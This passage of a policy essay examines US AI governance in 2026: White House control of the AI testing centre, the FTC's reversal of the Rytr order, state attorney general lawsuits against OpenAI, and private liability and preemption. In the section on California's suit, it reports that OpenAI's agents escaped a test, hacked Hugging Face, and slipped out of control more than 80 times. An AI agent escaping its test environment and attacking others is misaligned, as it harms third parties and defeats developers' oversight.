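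If the government only asked, it needed no law, and nobody could challenge the request in court. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Ball concluded in June that frontier developers now needed the government's explicit approval in practice, whatever the executive order said. Such a system binds developers as licensing would, but it lacks the published criteria that would let anyone check whether officials apply it fairly.

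### White House control of the testing centre

In early June, White House officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, but five months later the centre still hadn't resumed publishing.

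By then the White House was also taking charge of the centre's staff. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

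Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That is plausible, since officials largely ignored the centre when they restricted Fable and Mythos.

No one has shown that the White House changed a test result. The pause on publishing covered every company's models, so it doesn't look like an attack on any one of them. A struggle over who controls AI policy is a simpler explanation. Some officials complained to The Wall Street Journal that the executive order assigned a new group the work that the centre was already doing.

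The pause still makes political bias harder to detect. If the centre had published comparable tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, outsiders could have judged whether Anthropic's model was unusually dangerous. An informal reporting line also makes bias harder to detect, because it may leave no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

### Leniency and the Rytr order

A government can also favour companies by treating them leniently. The clearest public example involving an AI company in this period is Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool could turn a few words from a user into a detailed product review full of invented facts, and that some subscribers had used it to produce thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the commission's order barred it from selling any service for generating reviews.

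In December 2025, the FTC set that order aside, saying that the original complaint had failed to show a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration had told the commission to review its past orders for such burdens.

This looks more like a change of policy than a favour. The FTC's two Republican commissioners had voted against the case in 2024, before Trump returned to office. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had objected to blaming the maker of a general tool for what dishonest users might do with it, and as chairman in 2025 he acted on that published view. The FTC also kept pursuing companies that lied about their AI products. In February 2025, for instance, it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

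The public can judge the Rytr decision only because the FTC had to undo a formal order and explain why. If the FTC had never opened the case, it would not have had to explain that choice. The 2024 dissents were also valuable evidence, but no Democratic commissioners were left to write one in 2025 because Trump had removed them.

Leniency can be hard to detect. Suppose an agency receives 20 equally strong complaints, ten about the president's friends and ten about his opponents, and pursues eight of the opponents and two of the friends. The public sees ten sound cases against defendants who all broke the rules. It doesn't see the bias, because only the agency has the full list of complaints, including the ten it dropped, eight of which concerned friends.

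Courts do little to reveal which companies an agency has spared, because those companies won't sue and outsiders may have no right to. A company that the agency pursued could argue that the agency spared others, but it would need evidence about them. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that defendants must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before they can demand the prosecutors' files on the subject, which are often where that evidence would be.

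If a judge finds that officials restricted Anthropic and spared a rival with the same flaw, the judge can lift the restriction on Anthropic but will not normally impose one on the rival. Lawsuits therefore tend to document harsh treatment rather than lenient treatment, so a list of known episodes will understate favouritism.

### Telling bias from inexperience

Officials can mistreat a company because they dislike it or because they are incompetent. Ball saw both in the June letter.

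Inexperience and bias predict different treatment of other companies. Suppose that after a warning like Amazon's, inexperienced officials would restrict any company's model half the time, while biased officials would restrict a company they dislike 90% of the time and a company they like 10% of the time. If the two explanations start out equally likely, seeing officials restrict a company they dislike raises the chance of bias to 64%. If officials then do not restrict a company they like after a similar warning, the chance rises to 76%. If they restrict that company too, it falls to 26%.

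The restriction on GPT-5.6 was only roughly similar, so it should lower suspicion about the June letter by less than that. Better comparisons would settle more:

| Evidence | Bias predicts | Inexperience predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two models have the same flaw | Officials restrict only the disliked company's | Officials react to both, or miss both |
| A company fixes the flaw but not the relationship | The restriction stays | The restriction ends |
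| A company mends the relationship but not the flaw | The restriction ends | The restriction stays |
| Officials gain technical staff | Treatment remains unequal | Mistakes become rarer and treatment evens out |
| Internal messages from before the decision | They discuss the company's politics | They discuss the flaw, perhaps wrongly |

A court can order officials to hand over some of this evidence, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could obtain more. Published test results would provide the first kind without anyone having to sue.

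By these standards, the supply chain designation is the strongest evidence of improper motives. Inexperience doesn't explain it well, because defence officials had used Claude for more than a year and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Some of their written reasons concerned how the company talked to the press. However, improper motives need not be partisan, since officials may mainly have wanted better contract terms.

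Inexperience explains much more of the June letter. Officials had never restricted a model before, had received a serious warning from a credible company, and reversed themselves in under three weeks. The reversal alone doesn't rule out bias, because officials could have relented for political reasons. The orders to the testing centre look mostly like a contest for control, and the Rytr decision looks like sincere deregulation.

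This evidence is too limited to conclude that American officials can't regulate AI fairly. All of it comes from one administration, the severe cases mostly involve one company, and two courts disagree about the most important of them. It does show that officials with broad security powers can do a company great harm before anyone establishes why they acted. Just Security notes a widespread suspicion that senior officials are picking favourites. Companies and foreign governments have to plan around that suspicion even if it is wrong.

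Supporters of regulation and supporters of liability can both cite these episodes as evidence for their side. Out of Control opposes an "FDA for AI" but argues that unexplained orders are worse than formal licensing and that Congress should write clear standards. A supporter of liability can reply that the same president would control whoever applied those standards.

But relying on liability wouldn't have protected Anthropic either. In 2026 the United States had no AI regulator with the power to block a model, but officials still blocked two. Governments will keep their powers over purchasing and exports whether they choose regulation or liability. A law that let a regulator refuse a model only on narrow grounds would therefore do little to restrain a hostile president unless it also stopped officials from using those powers to get around it.

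## Elected attorneys general and the politics of public lawsuits

State attorneys general, unlike the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, do not answer to the president. Voters elect them in 43 states, and the other states choose theirs without any say from Washington. By mid-November 2026, eleven attorneys general had sued OpenAI. Nine of them were Republicans, even though a Republican president wanted light regulation of AI.

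Attorneys general are also politicians, and many want higher office. Eleven states elected governors in 2024, and sitting attorneys general won three of those races. A country that distrusts its federal agencies can turn to these officials instead, but their ambitions may influence which cases they bring.

### Suing without an AI law

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can use it against an AI company without waiting for a new statute. Someone who sues over an injury has to prove that the company caused it, but an attorney general usually has to show only that the company's claims were likely to mislead people. A developer breaks such a law by advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it knows that the chatbot isn't.

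Laws against deception mainly target a company's promises. A developer that had never mentioned safety would be harder to sue under them than one that boasted about it, so these laws give developers some reason to promise less.

The other old tool is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, traditionally by blocking a road or polluting a river. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay for the clean-up. States and cities have tried to extend nuisance law to dangerous products, with mixed results. A California appeals court let local governments use it against lead paint companies in 2017, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Nobody knows yet whether careless testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance.

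Courts can also order a company to change its practices, give up profits or pay penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a judge counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million. Private plaintiffs who have lost money can sue under the same law, but only public lawyers can collect its penalties.

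An attorney general can usually demand documents by subpoena before filing a case, whereas a private plaintiff normally has to sue first.

### The enforcement clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The two best-known state laws on frontier AI rely on elected attorneys general for enforcement. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. A large developer that fails to do so, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for warning about risks, but a hospital harmed by a model cannot sue for the penalty.

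New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. The legislature originally passed it with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Individuals can't sue over a breach because the law creates no private right of action.

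These penalties are too low to change much by themselves. The developer in the earlier examples refused to buy a $20 million safeguard, and a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not change its mind. It would have to expect fines for more than 20 separate violations. Both laws also depend heavily on one person in each state. If California's attorney general decides to overlook a breach of SB 53, nobody else can collect the penalty.

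### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

| Filed | Attorney general | Election in 2026 | Main orders sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | James Uthmeier (Republican) | Won the office he already held by appointment | No new models without outside guardrails; no ChatGPT for minors |
| Eight states, 14 October | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Six of the eight offices were on the ballot | Changes to ChatGPT; in some suits, limits on self-improving models |
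| Texas, 23 October | Ken Paxton (Republican) | Ran for the US Senate and lost | Outside approval of new models; no ChatGPT for minors |
| California, 16 November | Rob Bonta (Democrat) | Re-elected on 3 November | Changes to how OpenAI tests models; surrender of profits |

Florida's suit has ten consumer protection counts and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Uthmeier had already been investigating the company and had widened the investigation to possible crimes (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). On 28 September he asked for the orders in the table. His central allegation is that ChatGPT spurred young people to commit crimes and violence (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

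The eight states that followed in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report. Some states want a court to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No laboratory knows how to prove that, so granting the request might ban the work outright.

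OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users "that many other AI products lack", and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that everything the states allege may have happened before then. But a watchdog group, Common Sense Media, had just found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

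Paxton made similar claims in Texas nine days later. He asked the court to appoint an evaluator whose approval OpenAI would need for any new model (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). He also wants penalties of $10,000 per violation (WBAP, *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims*, 2026).

California's case is mostly about what OpenAI does inside its laboratory. It followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI did too little monitoring when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under control. He writes that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during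 testing.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta may still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unfair practice. But his choice suggests the older laws are worth more to him. Under SB 53, he could win at most about $80 million for the 80 incidents, even if each were a separate violation.

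OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator wants. A judge can now order OpenAI to produce the rest, so Bonta has more power to investigate its testing than the federal testing centre does.

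### What elections do to enforcers

In an old joke, AG stands for "aspiring governor". *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?*, a 2010 article by the political scientist Colin Provost, examines how the ambitions of attorneys general relate to the policies they pursue in office.

There are better numbers for judges. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon examined more than 22,000 sentences for assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. The state's trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years. Huber and Gordon found that sentences got longer as a judge's next vote approached, and they attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra prison time to this effect.

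It seems likely that elections affect attorneys general at least as much as judges, because attorneys general choose whom to sue and when, and can announce the suit at a press conference. Judges have to sentence whoever comes to court, and few voters hear about it. But the study doesn't establish whether the longer sentences were wrong, since judges may have been too lenient when voters weren't watching. In an earlier paper, Gordon and Huber used a formal model to argue that elections can improve prosecutors' work, because a prosecutor who needs convictions to win votes has a reason to find out first whether the accused is guilty.

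Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, a 2014 law review article, that public enforcers often pursue large awards for reasons that have little to do with deterring harm. The incentive to do so is strongest where an office keeps part of what it wins, which is common in the states. But an office that gives everything to the treasury may still seek large sums, because they are an easy way to show voters that it is doing something. Lemos and Minzner base their argument on how these offices work rather than on a statistical test like Huber and Gordon's.

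Attorneys general have reason to think about money. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims from nearly every state over harm to young users. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement made attorneys general more eager to bring cases against technology companies, and much of the argument against OpenAI resembles the one against Meta.

### When ambition gets officials to act

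An elected attorney general looking for attention will take on cases that a cautious agency would avoid. The best precedent is tobacco, where for about a decade state lawsuits did much of what a regulator would have done. Mississippi's attorney general sued the cigarette companies in 1994, and other states followed. In 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no authority to, and Congress didn't grant that authority until 2009.

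In his 2015 book *Federalism on Trial*, Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, describes how attorneys general used coordinated lawsuits and settlements to change the way drug companies across the country marketed and priced their products.

The tobacco settlement also supports Lemos and Minzner's argument. The companies' payments depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell, so the states acquired a financial interest in the companies they had sued. States that settled with an AI developer for a share of its future revenue would have the same problem.

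Federal inaction on AI in 2026 resembles federal inaction on tobacco in the 1990s. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and federal officials have shown little interest in suing developers over harm to consumers. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). States can keep this up only if the federal government doesn't override their laws. When the Federal Communications Commission suggested in 2025 that it might use its powers to override state AI laws, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in a letter (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta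 Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

Having so many offices also makes it harder for a company to buy protection, because if one attorney general doesn't act, another can still investigate. Elon Musk, whose AI product Grok competes with ChatGPT, was a major funder of Paxton's Senate campaign. Grok has been criticized for letting users turn photographs, including some of children, into fake pornography. Klibanoff reports that Texas had taken no action against Musk, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation.

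California's office has faced suspicion too. Bonta made a deal with OpenAI that allowed it to restructure as a for-profit company. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged him to reopen the deal, arguing that it failed to protect the company's charitable mission (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). Six months later he sued OpenAI over its testing. The lawsuit is legally separate from the deal and doesn't settle whether the deal was too lenient, but California was willing to sue a company headquartered there.

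Party rivalry strengthens these checks in some cases and makes them less reliable in others. By Nolette's count, groups of states filed about 160 suits against the first Trump administration in four years, roughly twice the number filed against the Obama administration in eight years. Attorneys general mostly sue presidents of the other party. Consumer cases have usually drawn attorneys general from both parties, and 42 joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Eight brought the October suits against OpenAI. Xinhua called that effort bipartisan, though Arizona's attorney general was the only Democrat.

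### What ambition leaves out

Voters reward officials for dealing with visible harms. A teenager's suicide involves a named victim and a family with a lawyer. A flaw that might let terrorists build a weapon has no victims yet, so an official who forced a company to fix it would have nothing to show voters. A risk with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has only about a 4% chance of doing so in a four-year term, so an attorney general who ignores it will probably leave office before any disaster happens.

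Most of the suits fit this pattern, since their central examples are suicide, violence and bad medical advice. California's is a partial exception. Bonta is asking a court to deal with the risk of losing control of a model, which many experts consider the most serious long-term danger, and he didn't need to point to an injured consumer. But he opened his investigation only after the Hugging Face hack made headlines. Attorneys general may act on a large risk after a visible warning, much as courts would by awarding near-miss damages.

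OpenAI is the defendant in all eleven cases. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so an impartial official might well start with OpenAI. But if harm is roughly proportional to use, about half of it comes from other companies' chatbots, and none of the eleven suits names those companies. Some of the states' evidence came from findings OpenAI had published about its own models, the kind of disclosure that Ramakrishnan fears lawsuits will discourage.

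The orders that Florida and Texas want would make this imbalance worse. If a judge in Collin County, Texas, gave Paxton the evaluator he asked for, OpenAI would need permission for every new model, but its rivals would not. One trial court would in effect have created a licensing scheme for one company, at the request of a candidate whom a competitor was funding. Paxton's allegations could still be true even if he is biased, and a judge will decide the case on the evidence. But the judge won't consider whether Texas should have sued Grok as well.

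The use of private law firms raises a related worry. The eight October suits share the same outside counsel, and Texas hired several private lawyers, including one who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment. Outside lawyers add capacity, and a small office such as Idaho's could hardly take on OpenAI without them. But because the eight complaints share counsel and contain large identical passages, they are not independent judgments that OpenAI broke the law.

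### Were the suits timed for the election?

Nine of the eleven attorneys general filed within three weeks of the election on 3 November. This is weaker evidence of a political motive than it appears, because eight of them filed together on one day, so there were only two decisions about timing. Montana and West Virginia weren't electing an attorney general in 2026. The October date may also have had nothing to do with the election, since the Meta settlement and most of the revelations about OpenAI's agents had come in the previous three months, and lawyers need time to write a complaint.

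Paxton's timing is harder to defend. He filed 11 days before the vote, in the middle of what Klibanoff calls a "flurry" of suits against large companies. Uthmeier sued five months before the election but asked for an injunction only five weeks before it. He has a record of seeking attention. *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* (Payne, 2026) describes him as an "aggressive culture warrior" who has clashed with organisations from the National Football League to Planned Parenthood. Bonta waited until 13 days after his re-election, when the suit could no longer win him votes in that race.

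Huber and Gordon could detect the effect of elections because they had thousands of comparable cases from every point in the election cycle. The OpenAI suits were filed on only four dates, and no court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. The suits can show that state officials of both parties are willing to sue a leading developer without the president's approval, but not how many equally good cases those officials did not bring.

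Suing didn't guarantee votes either. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, lost her seat three weeks after accusing OpenAI of "hurting kids", while Arizona's Kris Mayes, who filed on the same day, kept hers. Republicans lost every statewide race in Texas, including Paxton's (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). AI probably had little to do with any of these results.

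The election created a useful test, because Democrats will replace Republicans as attorney general in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, three of the states now suing OpenAI. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) notes that attorneys general typically have broad discretion to bring or drop cases. If the new attorneys general review the suits and continue them, that will be some evidence that the suits have merit beyond helping the campaigns of the officials who filed them. If they drop the suits, it will be hard to tell whether the cases were weak or the new officials just have different political allies. The Texas case will be especially interesting because the new attorney general could keep the suit against OpenAI and also open an investigation into Grok.

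## Do private lawsuits escape politics?

A newly elected attorney general can drop the state's case against OpenAI, but not a case brought by a family. People who distrust officials value private lawsuits for this reason, and Congress relied on this advantage long before AI.

### Why Congress pays people to sue

In *The Litigation State*, Sean Farhang, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that Congress deliberately left much of American regulation to private plaintiffs, partly so that its laws would be enforced even when presidents opposed them. A president who dislikes a law can appoint an agency head who neglects it, but Congress can get around that by giving individuals a private right of action. To make suing worthwhile, Congress often multiplies the damages or makes a losing company pay the winner's lawyers.

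Farhang gathered data on when Congress enacted these incentives between 1887 and 2004, and used a statistical model to see what made them more likely. Conflict between Congress and the president was a powerful predictor. Democratic control of Congress, interest group pressure, and the majority party's risk of losing the next election also mattered. A party that expects to lose power has good reason to want enforcers whom its successors can't replace.

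One of Farhang's cases is the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Civil rights groups wanted an agency that could order employers to stop discriminating. Republicans whose votes the bill needed did not want a Democratic administration running such an agency, so they accepted private lawsuits instead, with legal fees for plaintiffs who won.

Private plaintiffs now bring most of the lawsuits that enforce federal statutes. Burbank and Farhang, in *Rights and Retrenchment*, count more than 1.25 million of these private suits in a single decade. *Legislating for Litigation* puts the private share above 95% and traces much of the growth since the late 1960s to Democratic Congresses facing Republican presidents. A Democratic Congress will again face a Republican president in January 2027.

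Distrust of the executive is therefore an established reason for choosing lawsuits. But in Farhang's account, that distrust is mostly about policy rather than favouritism. A Congress that invites lawsuits may want stricter enforcement than the president voters elected would pursue. The study shows that legislators expect presidents to find lawsuits hard to control, but it does not show that courts treat companies fairly.

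Presidents seem to have agreed with the legislators. Reagan's officials saw private suits as an obstacle to deregulation and campaigned to reduce them. Burbank and Farhang find that the campaign largely failed in Congress but did much better in the Supreme Court, where few voters were paying attention.

### Legislatures decide who may sue

Legislatures can choose whether to invite private lawsuits, and California and New York declined to in their frontier AI laws. A 2026 House Republican privacy bill would likewise rely on the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general for enforcement, while Democrats have supported letting individuals sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*.

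The parties' positions are less fixed than that suggests. *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* examines bills introduced from 1989 to 2018 and documents growing Republican support for private rights of action in the last eight of those years. In 2021, Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks and left enforcement to private citizens, who could collect at least $10,000 from anyone who helped with one. Opponents usually block a state law by suing the official who enforces it, but this law had no such official. The Biden administration sued Texas anyway and failed to stop the law.

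Private enforcement therefore protected the Texas law from a hostile president, as its supporters say it can. But the legislature that passed the law had strong political aims of its own, so a law that is hard for a president to block can still be partisan.

People injured by AI can already bring ordinary tort claims, so part of the political fight over private liability is whether Congress will take those claims away.

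### Federal pressure on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It directed federal agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws.

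An executive order can't repeal a state law, and these tools work best against laws that officials enforce. A state can promise that its attorney general won't sue an AI company, but it can't promise that an injured person with a tort claim won't.

Congress could stop injured people from suing. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, sets out what the administration wants from Congress. The administration opposes a new federal rulemaking body for AI and, in the section on children, "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection but could not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

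If Congress adopted that last clause and judges treated damages as a penalty, a hospital attacked by criminals using an AI model would lose its state claim against the developer. A family suing over a chatbot's own conversations would be in a stronger position, because no third party committed a crime.

The wording of earlier proposals raised the same worry. In 2025, Congress considered a ban on state regulation of AI. A critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the ban would block wrongful death suits, because the Supreme Court counts common law, the law judges make case by case, as a form of regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

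A federal regulator's approval can also block private claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient hurt by a heart catheter could not sue its maker under state law for a faulty design, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. If an AI law worked the same way, a partisan regulator could approve a friendly developer's model, which would protect the developer from private lawsuits as well as regulatory action.

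The bills of 2026 differ widely on private lawsuits:

- **Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft (March).** The contents list published by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, includes developer liability, a federal right to sue and limits on contracts that waive liability. Alston & Bird, a law firm, names developer liability as one of the draft's main differences from the White House framework.
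- **The FRONTIER Act (July).** Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored this House bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks. PolicyRisk reports that it would also give licensed assessors of AI models broad immunity, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.
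- **A Senate draft (September).** It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **A House Democrat's draft (October).** It aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

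A ban on new state obligations allows lawsuits only if a jury's verdict does not count as a new obligation. Legislators who want to keep private liability should therefore preserve tort claims explicitly, rather than leave judges to decide whether the ban covers them. The immunity for assessors also limits lawsuits. If a lax assessor passed a dangerous model and the resulting attack cost a hospital $5 million but killed or injured no one, the hospital would probably have no claim against the assessor.

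### The Justice Department joins xAI's lawsuits

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the law. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side 15 days later. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law unconstitutionally made companies guard against unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

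Weiser agreed not to enforce the law or open an investigation under it until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. A magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. The court had still not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

Meanwhile, the legislature rewrote the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the new version drops the duty of care and mainly requires companies to give people information about automated decisions. In National Law Review's view, xAI's suit influenced the change. The suit was probably not the only cause, since the governor had doubts when he signed the original law and legislators had already tried to amend it in 2025.

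Only Weiser could have enforced the original law, so one agreement with him suspended it completely. That agreement would not have bound individual Coloradans if they had been able to sue. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the new law again leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but it also sets out how to divide fault in discrimination suits that people can bring under existing law.

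The department also helped xAI in cases outside Colorado. In June it asked a court to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over pollution from an xAI data centre (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). In August it supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

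Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, so this record looks like favouritism. The Colorado filing is weak evidence of it, because Trump's order had criticised that law by name four months before xAI sued. The Minnesota filing is harder to explain as settled policy, because the White House framework praises a federal law against deepfake abuse. A fair test would also require knowing whether the department refused to help other AI companies in similar cases.

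Despite the department's support for xAI, the judge refused on 4 September to block the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The government had to argue in public and the judge was free to reject its position, whereas an agency head could lose her job for refusing a private request from the White House.

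### Elected judges and out-of-state companies

Although presidents can't fire judges, voters can remove many state judges. In *Court Politics*, Tabarrok and Helland (1999) counted 23 states that elected judges, ten of them in partisan elections. They predicted that elected judges would be generous to local plaintiffs at the expense of out-of-state companies, which can't vote. These judges also need campaign money, and the lawyers who bring injury cases donate to them and benefit from large awards.

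Richard Neely, a former judge on West Virginia's highest court, wrote that giving out-of-state companies' money to injured locals helped him sleep and improved his "job security", according to the Independent Institute.

Tabarrok and Helland tested the prediction in *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards*, using data on 75,000 tort awards and adjusting for differences in injuries, incomes and poverty. They found that when a local plaintiff beat an out-of-state defendant, the average award was 42% higher in states with partisan elections. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to bias against outsiders and the rest to generally larger awards against businesses.

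Helland and Tabarrok tested whether larger awards in states with partisan judicial elections were due to the elections or to state laws that favour plaintiffs. They looked at cases between citizens of different states that went to federal court, where judges apply state law but are appointed for life. If state law were the cause, awards should have been larger in federal court too. The comparison supported the economists' view that elections were responsible.

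Most of the largest AI developers are based in California, so they are outsiders almost everywhere else. They can partly avoid this disadvantage, because a defendant can usually move a case from state court to federal court if it and the plaintiff come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A plaintiff can sometimes prevent the move by also suing a local company.

The awards in these studies are more than 25 years old, and none involved AI. But the bias the studies found differs from a president's favouritism, because an elected judge in West Virginia has the same reason to be generous with OpenAI's money as with xAI's, whichever company the president prefers. The greater risk is that developers pay too much in some states, and perhaps too little in their home state, where their employees vote.

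### Which AI harms reach court

Most private lawsuits need a willing lawyer. American injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, often a third, and earn nothing if they lose. If a case against an AI developer costs $1 million to prepare and has a 40% chance of success, the lawyer needs a claim of at least $7.5 million to break even on average (⅓ × 40% × $7.5 million = $1 million). Someone with a stronger case but a smaller loss may never find a lawyer.

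The private suits against chatbot companies fit this pattern. After Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, over four suicides and three mental health crises. These cases have a named victim, potentially large damages and, above all, saved conversations that show which model was involved and what it wrote. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack usually can't prove either of those things.

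In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, which allowed product liability claims to proceed. She also let claims continue against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure. The ruling gave later plaintiffs an argument to use, but it was an early decision by one trial judge. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), by the lawyer Lena Kempe, overstates the ruling's importance by calling it "a complete game-changer".

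The largest payment, Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, came from a copyright case unrelated to safety. Copyright law lets authors claim a set range of damages for each work without proving what they lost, and a class action combined nearly half a million works at about $3,000 each. Few lawyers would have sued Anthropic over one book. Legislators had made these claims valuable decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

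| Harm | Chance of a private lawsuit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | High | Saved conversations and large damages |
| Copying books to train a model | High | Set damages for each work, and many authors can sue together |
| A cyberattack on a hospital | Uncertain | Large losses, but the hospital has to identify the model |
| A $2,000 scam written by AI | Low | The fee is too small, and the victim may not know AI was involved |
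| A skipped safety test that has hurt nobody | Very low | Nobody has an injury to sue over |

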